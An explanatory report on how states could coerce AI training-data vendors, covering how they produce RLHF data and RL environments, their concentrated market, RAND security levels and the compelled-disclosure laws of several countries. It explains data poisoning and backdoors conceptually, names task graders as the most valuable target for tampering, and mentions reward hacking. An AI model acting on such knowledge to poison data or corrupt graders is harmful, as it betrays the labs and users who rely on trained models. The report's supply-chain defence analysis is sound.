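# State coercion of AI training data vendors and the security of the data supply chain

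## What data vendors do and what securing them means

A data vendor is a firm that produces, labels or supplies training data for AI developers. Its biggest customers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the few other companies that train large general-purpose models ("labs"). A model first learns from a huge body of text and images, much of it public. During post-training, it learns from demonstrations, human ratings and graded tasks. Most post-training data has to be created, and labs pay vendors to create a large part of it.

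Data vendors are international businesses. Surge AI, one of the largest, draws on more than a million gig workers from 50 countries, according to a Contrary Research profile. A vendor's owners, offices, servers and subcontractors also create jurisdictional ties, which are links that give a government leverage over the firm. A government might use that leverage to read a vendor's files and learn what a lab is building, or to change the data so that the finished model misbehaves. Securing a vendor means making both difficult and detecting them when they happen. This applies whether the government is that of China, India or the United States.

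### What labs buy

The simplest product is a label or a rating. A worker marks what an image shows, or reads two answers from a model and records which is better and why. Labs use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that shifts a model towards the answers people prefer. Vendors also sell demonstrations, which are worked solutions that experts write for a model to imitate. Training a model on them is called supervised fine-tuning. For work with no single right answer, such as a legal memo, labs buy rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. Surge sells all of these, as well as red-teaming, in which workers try to make a model break its safety rules.

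Much of the new money goes on reinforcement learning (RL) environments, simulated task settings in which a model learns by trial and reward. As Barber and Denain explain for the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a task and a set of permitted actions, such as clicking buttons or running code. A grader, typically an automatic test or another model with a rubric, scores the model's attempt, and the training process then adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the task is to find five-year growth rates for a list of companies, and the grader checks the figures. A cloned spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports just one. Terminology varies, and Brendan Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, speaks of worlds, apps and tasks in Sequoia Capital's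 *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at environment start-ups and labs, nine by call and nine in writing. Several said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. These figures are recollections from a small, anonymous group that includes sellers, so they are best treated as rough orders of magnitude. The premium for exclusivity is the most relevant figure for security. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so labs already pay heavily to keep rivals from having the same data.

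Two kinds of company compete for this business. Surge, Mercor, Handshake, Turing and micro1 recruit qualified people and connect them with labs, and several now build environments too. Mechanize, Prime Intellect and many smaller start-ups started with environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies in this second group, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Labs also make some data themselves, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

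### The path of an order

A lab usually orders data after its researchers run experiments and find something the model still cannot do. They write a specification for data that would fix the problem, and the vendor's managers turn it into instructions for workers. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), an opinion piece for the legal site Lawfare, describes labs coming back repeatedly as each round of training exposes new gaps.

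The vendor then finds workers. Surge recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, which gives applicants tests that mimic the job. Some orders need specialists. Dagher reports that for one evaluation suite, Mercor assembled 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who each spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software.

During production, software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or bankers design the tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts. Some start-ups hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites like DoorDash, according to Kourabi and Patel. This adds more people, and possibly another country, to the lab's data supply chain.

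Vendors check quality during or after data production. Surge monitors its annotators with hidden quizzes, manual review and machine-learning tools. Environment builders test their graders against reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score without doing the task. They also check that a task is hard but possible; several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One founder told them that maintaining quality while scaling is the industry's main bottleneck. Dagher quotes that remark as Epoch AI's conclusion, but it is one interviewee's opinion. These checks are meant to catch careless work and faulty graders, not an expert who deliberately alters an example and knows what the reviewers look for.

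Vendors often deliver their work as a Docker container, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. In other cases, people work inside the lab's own systems. OpenAI has a private contractor platform named Feather, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic has built a platform for dealing with its vendors. Once the data enters training, it can stay in use for a long time, because labs reuse environments for later models and feed the logs of old runs back into training. A bad environment could therefore affect several generations of models.

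Surge works under non-disclosure agreements and reveals little about itself, and its rivals are not much more open about who can access what. The access rights below are inferred from the workflow, not from an audit.

| Step | Who can read | Who can change |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The lab's data team and the vendor's managers; workers see the part that concerns them | The lab; the vendor's managers when they rewrite it as instructions |
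| Recruitment | Recruiters see applicants' records; applicants see sample tasks | Recruiters, by choosing who gets in |
| Production | Engineers, domain experts, subcontractors, the vendor's managers and system administrators | The same people, each within their own tasks; administrators everywhere |
| Quality control | Reviewers and the vendor's managers | Reviewers, by editing, approving or rejecting |
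| Delivery and training | The vendor's delivery engineers, then the lab's staff | The vendor until the lab takes a fixed copy, and afterwards too if the vendor hosts or updates the product |

More people handle the data during production than at any other stage. The most valuable single item to tamper with is probably a task's grader, since it scores every attempt the model makes at that task.

### What a vendor holds

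A vendor that sells data non-exclusively has to keep its own copy, and one that sells exclusively may well keep one for repairs and repeat orders. Vendors also hold the lab's specifications, which may be worth more to a rival than the data. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, points out that vendors work closely with labs during training, and so can learn a good deal about the models in development and the capabilities the labs want to improve. Anyone who read a year's worth of a lab's orders would learn what the lab considers its model's weaknesses.

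Vendors whose contractors rate a lab's model outputs receive those outputs, quite possibly including some from models the public has not seen. Contractors who work on a lab's platform need credentials, and an intruder at the vendor could use these to get into the lab's systems. Vendors also test, hire and pay large numbers of contractors, so they must keep records of who these people are, where they live and what they know. An intelligence service could use those records to find someone to bribe or threaten.

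Some of this material gets out without espionage. In July 2025, two documents for Surge's workers leaked. One, a Google Doc that was public by mistake, contained safety guidelines for training chatbots on subjects such as medical advice and violence. The other was a spreadsheet of websites to use and avoid when training Anthropic's Claude. Mercor had a much larger breach in 2026.

### How big the market is, and how concentrated

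Estimates of the market's size differ by more than a factor of ten. Contrary Research cites one estimate of $2.6 billion for data labelling in 2026, and another, which also counts data collection, of $3.8 billion in 2024 and $17.1 billion by 2030. Its own estimate, calculated from AI spending, is $35 billion to $70 billion.

The lowest figure looks too low. Mercor reached $2 billion in gross annualised revenue in mid-2026, Handshake $1 billion and micro1 $500 million. That is $3.5 billion from three vendors, before counting Surge, which took in $1.2 billion in 2024 and has published nothing since. (Annualised figures scale up a recent period to a full year, so they flatter a growing company.)

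The highest figure has weaker support. Contrary Research starts from about $700 billion of capital spending by five American technology companies, assigns half of it to computing, and assumes that spending on data equals 10 to 20 per cent of that half. That percentage comes from the chief executive of Turing, a data vendor, and much of the computing serves customers instead of training models. Applying the same percentage to OpenAI's research computing, which Barber and Denain put at around $19 billion for 2026, gives $1.9 billion to $3.8 billion for one very large buyer, which is closer to the other evidence. Hovde, citing *Time*, gives roughly $1 billion a year for each leading lab in 2025, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Five or six buyers at $1 billion to $3 billion each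 would make a market of $5 billion to $18 billion, but this is a rough guess. Sources disagree even about past revenue. Contrary Research puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it at over $1.4 billion.

There is less doubt that the market is concentrated. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies have more than 75 per cent of it. There are also few buyers, and most of Surge's customers buy from its rivals too, so a state that gained access to one large vendor could reach several labs at once. Some vendors are start-ups with fewer than 20 people, which seem unlikely to have much of a security team.

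Sources disagree about how easily a lab could drop a vendor it no longer trusted. Dagher thinks switching is too costly because a handful of firms hold the know-how. Contrary Research calls switching costs low and gives a good example. After Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with it amid doubts about its neutrality. The business went largely to similar vendors, such as Surge and Mercor. A lab can evidently leave one large vendor quickly, but leaving all of them would be much harder, which matters if one government has power over most of the market.

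### What there is to protect

Security engineers usually separate confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the distinction carries over to training data:

- Confidentiality means that only people the lab has approved can read the data, the specifications and the model outputs that go with them.
- Integrity means that the data reaching the training run is what the lab ordered, with no unauthorised change to examples, labels or graders.
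- Availability means that the lab can get the data, and the people who make it, when it needs them.

Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which someone adds or changes training examples to make the trained model behave as they want. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular input, called the trigger, appears. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but it can also do cruder damage, such as making a model worse at a whole subject.

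Ordinary security practice covers these three properties unevenly. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) compares the data that goes into AI systems with established security standards and finds that many of the risks are familiar and that access controls, monitoring and encryption can reduce them. Poisoning and backdoors are the exceptions. Encryption protects a file between the vendor and the lab, but it doesn't stop an approved worker from putting a bad example in the file beforehand.

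Availability gets less attention, though Hovde raises the possibility of a foreign competitor blocking American researchers' access to key datasets. A lab would notice the loss of access at once, but it might not notice the theft of a specification or a change to a grader.

### Four routes for a state

A government can obtain or change a vendor's data by breaking into the vendor's systems. Its hackers might steal a password, trick an employee or exploit a flaw in the vendor's software. Most commercial security is designed to prevent this kind of attack, called intrusion.

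A state can also recruit an insider. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, lists bribery, extortion and placing candidates in jobs among the ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. All of these also work against a vendor. Placement could be especially easy if the vendor hires many remote contractors, since the state's candidate may only have to pass the entry test.

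A third possibility is that the government compels the vendor to hand over data (compelled disclosure) or to change data or systems that a customer relies on (compelled alteration), perhaps with a secrecy order that forbids the vendor to tell anyone. The vendor's own administrators carry out the order with their normal permissions, so no one has to break in, and any safeguard the administrators can switch off gives the customer little protection.

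The state can also buy data as a customer, directly or through a company, and several American vendors already sell to Chinese labs. It can also invest in the vendor, which Hovde sees as a way to obtain both valuable datasets and labs' trade secrets. A controlling stake could give the state influence over what the vendor delivers to all its customers, while buying a dataset only lets the state read its own copy. Obstacles include exclusivity clauses in contracts, export rules and government review of foreign investment.

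A state can combine these methods. It might buy a stake in a vendor and use it to place staff there, or demand the vendor's personnel records by legal order and use them to choose whom to recruit.

### RAND's security levels

Discussions of AI security often use a scale from SL1 to SL5, which RAND introduced in that 2024 study. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker that a system can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, use the same attackers and give their resources in full:

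| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
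| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, some with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion |

Only SL4 and SL5 count as withstanding a state. SL4 should stop most of the standard operations that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 times a year, but not an operation that such a power makes a top priority. SL5 is defined cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in mid-2024. Nevo has since written in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems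 and defend them at that level. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Applying the scale to a data vendor takes some care, because RAND wrote it for the theft of model weights, which a lab can lock up in a few guarded places, and left out training-data poisoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend it to know-how, such as training methods and strategies for choosing data. A lab's specifications are closer to know-how than to weights, because they too are compact and can leak in a conversation. But the study excludes raw datasets and deals mainly with confidentiality. The usual vendor model is also far from the scale's upper levels. The study's SL3 benchmark bans personal devices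 for AI research, while Surge's contractors work remotely on their own devices.

The security levels have a bigger gap on state coercion. RAND mostly assumes a foreign government acting in secret, and warns that organisations will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A vendor might earn SL4 against foreign hackers and still comply with a lawful order from the government of the country where it has its offices. A security level therefore covers intrusion and recruited insiders, but offers little assurance against state compulsion and almost none against a buyer with money.

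## Finding which governments can demand a vendor's data

A government can compel someone to hand over a vendor's data only if it has power over the company that controls the data, the machine that stores it, or a person who can log in and retrieve it. These are often in different countries, so the vendor's head office address is a poor guide to which governments can get the data. A better method is to list the countries where the vendor has any of these ties and then look up what each government may lawfully order.

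### Listing the ties

Most of the list of governments can be compiled from documents the vendor already has. Certificates of incorporation name the parent and its subsidiaries, and the shareholder register shows who owns them and who holds voting rights. Payroll and contractor records show the countries where people work. The cloud account shows where the live data and backups are stored. Contracts identify subcontractors, who should supply the same information about themselves and anyone they hire. Revenue by country shows which governments could threaten the vendor's sales.

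The most important information is which accounts can open which files and where the account holders live. A government can obtain far more data through ten resident engineers with administrator passwords than through a thousand resident annotators who each see one task at a time.

An investor's access to a vendor's data depends on its rights as well as the size of its stake. Hovde puts Meta's 49 per cent stake in Scale AI at $14 billion and notes that many in the industry saw it as akin to an acquisition. News reports at the time described the shares as non-voting. A shareholder without votes cannot normally demand a firm's customer files, so an order served on Meta would reach whatever Scale had shared with Meta, and perhaps nothing else. Since both companies are American, the deal gave no new government power over Scale. If a foreign company had bought the same stake, its government would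 have gained some power over Scale, at least indirectly. A reviewer should ask what information the investor may request, whether it appoints directors, and who has moved between the two firms. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal, and he presumably knew a lot about Scale's customers' orders.

A vendor's staff can tie it to a country that barely appears in its corporate documents. Sapien began in Canada and has a headquarters in San Francisco, but Hovde reports that it employs labellers around the world, particularly in China. She gives two commercial reasons for a vendor to set up there. The Chinese government offers the industry low-interest loans and cheap office space, and Chinese AI companies, which are large potential customers, sometimes have to use data processed in mainland China. Even if none of an American lab's work goes to China, the reviewer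 has to find out whether the vendor's Chinese team shares a file store, task queue or administrator with the team that serves the lab.

The list needs dates because a vendor's ownership can change, as Toloka's did. Toloka began as a crowdsourcing service inside Yandex, the Russian search company. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024, kept Toloka and renamed itself Nebius Group. In May 2025 Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment firm, led a $72 million investment in Toloka. Nebius then gave up its voting majority but kept most of the economic interest. On those facts Toloka is no longer Russian-owned. A reviewer should still get the current shareholder register and ask whether any staff, code repositories or old backups stayed in Russia.

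### What to ask about each tie

Six questions apply to every tie, whichever country is involved:

- Who may issue an order: a judge, a prosecutor, a minister or an intelligence officer?
- Who can receive it: any company, only certain kinds of provider, or an individual employee?
- What data does it cover, and does it extend to data stored abroad?
- Who reviews it, and can the vendor challenge it before complying?
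- May the vendor tell the lab?
- What happens to a company or person who refuses?

The second question needs care because many well-known surveillance laws apply only to communications or storage providers, and a data vendor may be neither. The cloud company that hosts the vendor's files almost certainly is one, so it needs its own entry on the list. The last question needs separate answers for companies and individuals, because a company can treat a fine on a subsidiary as a business expense, but an employee who faces prison will probably comply whatever head office wants.

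A government that can order a vendor to hand over data may not do so in practice. Hovde reports no case of a government serving such an order on a data vendor. Secrecy rules would hide some cases, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

### China's intelligence law

Arguments about Chinese suppliers usually depend on article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). It requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need from organisations and citizens. Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted premises, question people and take files, and article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings.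 Article 8 requires all this work to follow the law and respect people's rights.

Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security law, set out the broad reading within weeks of the law's passage. His *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) argued that earlier statutes mostly asked people to help stop foreign spies, while this one created duties to help China's own intelligence gathering. The law doesn't define "intelligence", and article 2 ties it to almost any national interest, including economic development. No provision expressly allows anyone to refuse. Several official bodies in North America read Chinese law similarly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) concludes that the party-state can compel Chinese firms to provide foreigners' data, and the NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence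 centre, warns that Chinese laws may oblige the local Chinese staff of American firms to assist.

Jeremy Daum, of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and others read the text more narrowly. On a narrow reading, the phrase "in accordance with the law" makes article 7 a general statement of duty, so officials need a specific power from elsewhere before they can demand anything. Article 11 describes the agencies' task as collecting information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security and interests, which sounds more like counterintelligence than stealing a customer's trade secrets. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, but no article sets a penalty for simply declining to help. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak commercial secrets, and article 27 gives everyone a right to complain.

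These are fair points about the text, but it also contains answers to most of them. Article 14 looks like the kind of specific power that article 7 is supposed to need. Translators differ on how strong it is. Tanner has the agencies "demand" help, while the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* has them "request" it, and the Chinese verb can mean either. Article 10 allows intelligence work at home and abroad, by any necessary means. Tanner points out that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. He also finds no procedure for suspending an improper demand, and thinks companies may have to complain to the same agencies that made it.

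This disagreement became a commercial dispute when Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, relied on a 2018 opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law could not force it to spy on its customers. The British firm Clifford Chance called the analysis sound but, according to the Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, added that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Other lawyers disagreed with Zhong Lun and noted that nobody had tested the law on this point. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questions Zhong Lun's independence because its managing partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary. This makes the opinion less reliable as neutral evidence but doesn't refute its legal argument.

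Experts also disagree about which companies the law covers. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who must help, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner reads the deletion as a concession, though he doubts that it helps foreign businesses much. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, Carlsson (2025) reads it as a deliberate choice to cover organisations of every kind. On her reading, the law applies to a foreign company's Chinese unit but not to the foreign parent, and it also applies to Chinese citizens living abroad. She thinks a Chinese parent's duties may extend to its foreign subsidiaries. Her reading of "organisations" seems more natural, since a company is ordinarily considered an organisation. Her view of foreign subsidiaries is less certain, because the law does not address them and she relies on general rules about corporate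 nationality.

For a vendor with people or files in China, another statute may make much of this argument unnecessary. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations and individuals to cooperate when police and state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. Those bodies must first go through "strict" approval procedures, which are internal to the state. Under article 48, a company that refuses can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan. So a Chinese subcontractor must hand over data when the security services ask for it under article 35, whatever article 7 means.

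Article 36 prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's permission. If an American court orders a Delaware company to produce files that its Chinese subsidiary holds in China, and China refuses permission, the two companies cannot comply with both countries' laws.

A reviewer can therefore record with high confidence that China can order any vendor office or subcontractor on its territory to hand over data. The narrower reading matters more for Chinese citizens who live abroad, because Chinese police cannot simply go to a vendor's office there.

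### The Pentagon's argument about Chinese employees

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, and Anthropic sued. On 17 March, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, made a new argument in a court declaration. Infobae's *El Pentágono advierte sobre riesgos en Anthropic por empleados chinos* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Michael said Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens, and that this raised the risk from an adversary if those employees complied with China's National Intelligence Law.

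Every leading American lab employs people from China. The same article cites an estimate that researchers of Chinese origin made up 38 to 40 per cent of the top AI talent at American institutions in 2023. The declaration said that other labs' security assurances and record of responsible conduct reduced the risk, but that Anthropic was different. Since its rivals also employed people from China, the objection was mainly to Anthropic's management.

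Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied that infiltration was a real danger but that the industry regarded Anthropic as the most rigorous company at controlling it. Anthropic had been early to divide its research into compartments and keep audit trails of who did what. If Hammond is right, Anthropic is an odd target for this argument. The dispute had begun over a different issue. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, objecting to mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement. At the May hearing, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the designation on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's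 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported, though the designation can stand even if the claim about Chinese staff is weak. The label more often goes to companies suspected of links to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

Nationality is a crude measure of how easily a government can coerce someone. Carlsson observes that a person outside China may be open to pressure through family or property there, whatever their citizenship. A Chinese citizen with no close relatives or assets in China may be harder to coerce than a naturalised Canadian whose parents live in Shanghai.

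Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes vetting people by their contacts and conduct, an approach modeled on American arms-export rules. Those rules permit some transfers to foreign employees after a check for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing dealings with the country's agents, or business interests there. Under the proposal, the depth of the check would depend on what the person can access. This also seems a better way to assess a vendor's staff list, provided that the vendor checks its administrators most closely and doesn't interrogate every annotator.

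The test also has to cover American citizens. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. section 1783, an American court can subpoena a US national living abroad to testify or produce documents, and can punish refusal as contempt. This power requires a court order and has a narrower purpose than China's intelligence law, but it reaches citizens abroad in much the same way. A Chinese or French lab would therefore have reason to record whether its vendor employs an American administrator.

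### The United States

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires certain providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored, in response to the kinds of warrant and order that already existed. Congress passed it after Microsoft had spent years fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. The Act covers providers of electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and of remote computing services, which offer computer storage or processing to the public. It does not give the American government access to everything an American company stores, though people often describe it that way.

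Whether a data vendor qualifies depends on what it is doing at the time. If it runs a chat system for annotators and project managers, it may well count as a communications provider for those messages. If it rents out annotation software and stores customers' uploads, it could be a remote computing service, though a vendor that serves three labs under negotiated contracts can argue that it does not offer the service "to the public". If it only makes a dataset and keeps a copy, it is probably neither. Courts have refused to treat an airline as a communications provider just because it sold tickets through a website, and selling training data over the internet seems similar.

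Falling outside the definition doesn't protect the vendor much. Prosecutors can use an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which applies to any company within the court's jurisdiction and covers documents the company controls, including those abroad. In the 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $1.825 million for its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches, even though the bank cited local secrecy law. Prosecutors may even find it easier to get data from a vendor outside the CLOUD Act, because the statute that the Act amended limits how the government gets customers' messages from a provider. In practice, prosecutors need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of those messages. A subpoena is usually enough for a company's own business records, and no judge has to approve it beforehand, although the company can ask a judge to quash it.

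Secrecy rules also differ. A judge can forbid a communications or storage provider to tell its customer about a warrant, but a company that receives a grand jury subpoena is normally free to discuss it unless a court order or a specific statute says otherwise. A lab's contract can therefore require the vendor to give notice of any demand it may lawfully disclose, which would cover many American subpoenas.

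Both tools require an investigation into a possible crime. The government can also demand information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that the Commerce Department uses to survey industries important to defence. It can use this power on any business without suspecting wrongdoing, and wilful refusal carries up to one year in prison. A survey of AI data vendors could cover their customers, products and capacity, which is much of what a rival government would like to know.

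The cloud company that stores the vendor's files clearly falls under the CLOUD Act. Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to go first to the business that owns the data, unless that would harm the investigation. This is only guidance, so an assessment of which governments can demand the data still has to include the host. The Act also allows agreements under which foreign governments can send orders directly to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and both also have separate powers to require technical changes to a system.

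Foreign intelligence collection follows different rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. Grayer's *FISA* (2026) lists phone companies, operators of the internet's main cables and email providers among those the government can compel. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A special court approves the programme's general rules, normally once a year, but does not approve individual targets.

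In April 2024 Congress widened the list of companies that must help with section 702 surveillance to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could do so. It exempted places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. As written, the new wording covers a data vendor, since nearly every business has servers or routers. The Justice Department promised to use it narrowly, but the promise isn't part of the statute. The government can't target an American lab under section 702, which excludes Americans and American companies, but a French or Chinese lab that emails its specifications to an American vendor has no such protection. If the foreign lab's staff were targets, the government could direct the vendor to hand over their messages and keep this secret.

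Whether the government can still issue new directives is a separate question, because the 2024 law set section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress first extended it to 30 April (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026), then added another 45 days. The programme expired in June, and its supporters hoped to revive it through the annual defence bill (Baratta, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, 2026). On 20 November two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were still pressing for renewal before the new Congress met (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

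Collection may be continuing despite the lapse. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* describes debate over the lapse's effect. A transition clause in the 2008 statute that created section 702 keeps existing authorisations and directives in force until they expire, and an authorisation can run for a year. Some phone companies had warned that they might stop cooperating anyway for fear of being sued. A reviewer in late 2026 should mark section 702 as "lapsed, old directives possibly still running, renewal likely enough to plan for" and check again when Congress passes the defence bill.

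### India and the European Union

Indian engineers build and run systems for vendors in many countries, and Hovde expects Indian data companies to grow. Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act allows the central government or a state government to order that information in "any computer resource" be intercepted, monitored or decrypted. The grounds include national defence, friendly relations with foreign states, public order and the investigation of any offence. Whoever is in charge of the computer must provide access and technical help, and can be imprisoned for up to seven years for refusing.

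No judge takes part in a section 69 order. Under rules from 2009, the top civil servant in the central or state home ministry normally signs it, and a committee of senior officials reviews orders at least every two months. An order lasts up to 60 days, with renewals up to 180, and the company must keep it strictly confidential. Indian police also have an ordinary power, under section 94 of the 2023 criminal procedure code, to demand documents and devices for an investigation. Section 69 is the greater concern because it combines broad grounds and secrecy with a long prison term for an individual who refuses. It has fewer outside checks than an American content warrant and, on paper, a harsher penalty than either of the Chinese provisions on cooperation.

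The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation is much narrower and applies only to criminal cases. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one participating member state has been able to send a production order directly to a service provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider must comply within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, wherever it keeps the data. A judge must approve any order for the contents of files or messages, and the offence must then generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A provider that disobeys can be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

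As with the CLOUD Act, much depends on who counts as a provider. The definition covers services that let users communicate and services that store or process users' data, if storage is "a defining component" of what the customer gets. A hosted annotation platform might therefore qualify, but a labelling contract would not. The vendor's cloud host certainly qualifies. Under the regulation, authorities must approach the business that controls the data before its host, unless that business is unknown or asking it could damage the investigation. In those cases, they can also order the host not to inform the vendor. The host doesn't have to decrypt anything, so it may be able to hand over only unreadable files.

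The regulation gives no powers to intelligence services, which operate under each member state's own law. EU law also restricts data transfers to other countries. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court order for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though other legal grounds for a transfer may exist. The Data Act requires cloud companies to resist foreign government access to non-personal data when that access would conflict with European law. A vendor can cite these rules in an American court, but the Bank of Nova Scotia's experience suggests the vendor may not win.

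### Russia, Kenya and the Philippines

Russia, like China, imposes a general duty to help. Article 15 of the law on the Federal Security Service (FSB) requires enterprises and organisations to assist the FSB in its work. Online services on a state register must also store users' messages and provide them to the security services, along with the means to decrypt them. A vendor with contributors in Russia should check whether its task platform could be added to that register, because the platform lets people exchange messages.

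Kenya and the Philippines both have large annotation workforces, and in both countries police need a court's approval to demand data under the main cybercrime law. Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 lets police apply for an order requiring a person in Kenya to produce specified data. The Philippines' Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 lets law enforcement officers with a court warrant demand data from any person or service provider, who then has 72 hours to comply. Security and intelligence laws in both countries add other powers.

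### A worked example

Suppose a lab is considering an invented vendor called Larkfield Data, a Delaware company that builds simulated office software with graded tasks. It rents servers in Ireland from an American cloud company. Its 40 engineers work for a subsidiary in Bangalore, and six of them have administrator access to everything. Another subsidiary employs 600 annotators in Manila, who write and check tasks in a web browser and can't download the full set. A subcontractor in Chengdu copies the look of commercial websites and sends back code. It receives screenshots and a style guide, but no customer names.

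| Tie | Data within reach | Main orders | Review | May it tell the lab? | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware parent | Everything the group controls | Grand jury subpoena; warrant where the CLOUD Act applies; Defense Production Act survey | Company can challenge a subpoena; judge approves a warrant | Usually for a subpoena; a judge can forbid it for a warrant | Contempt fines or jail; up to a year in prison under the survey power |
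| Irish servers | Stored files, readable only if the host has the keys | Irish warrant; EU production order to the host | Judge, for file contents | The host may have to stay silent | Up to 2% of the provider's worldwide turnover for an EU order |
| Bangalore engineers | Everything, through six administrators | Section 69 direction; police demand for documents | Officials only, for section 69 | No, under section 69 | Up to seven years in prison under section 69 |
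| Manila annotators | Tasks on screen; local staff records | Disclosure order backed by a cybercrime warrant | Judge | Depends on the warrant | Prison, a fine of 100,000 pesos, or both |
| Chengdu subcontractor | Screenshots, style guide, website code | Data Security Law article 35; intelligence law articles 7, 14 and 16 | Internal state approval | No, if it learns intelligence secrets | Up to 500,000 yuan for the firm; up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |

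As described, the Chinese tie gives access to almost nothing the lab would mind losing, though it is the tie most likely to alarm the lab. That would change if someone in Delaware gave the subcontractor an account on the main code repository to save time. The reviewer should check the repository's user list rather than rely on the contract.

The United States has the widest reach because it can compel the parent company, which controls the subsidiaries and can instruct any of them to send files. This adds little risk for an American lab, since the US government can already serve orders on the lab itself. A European or Chinese customer would see US access as the main problem.

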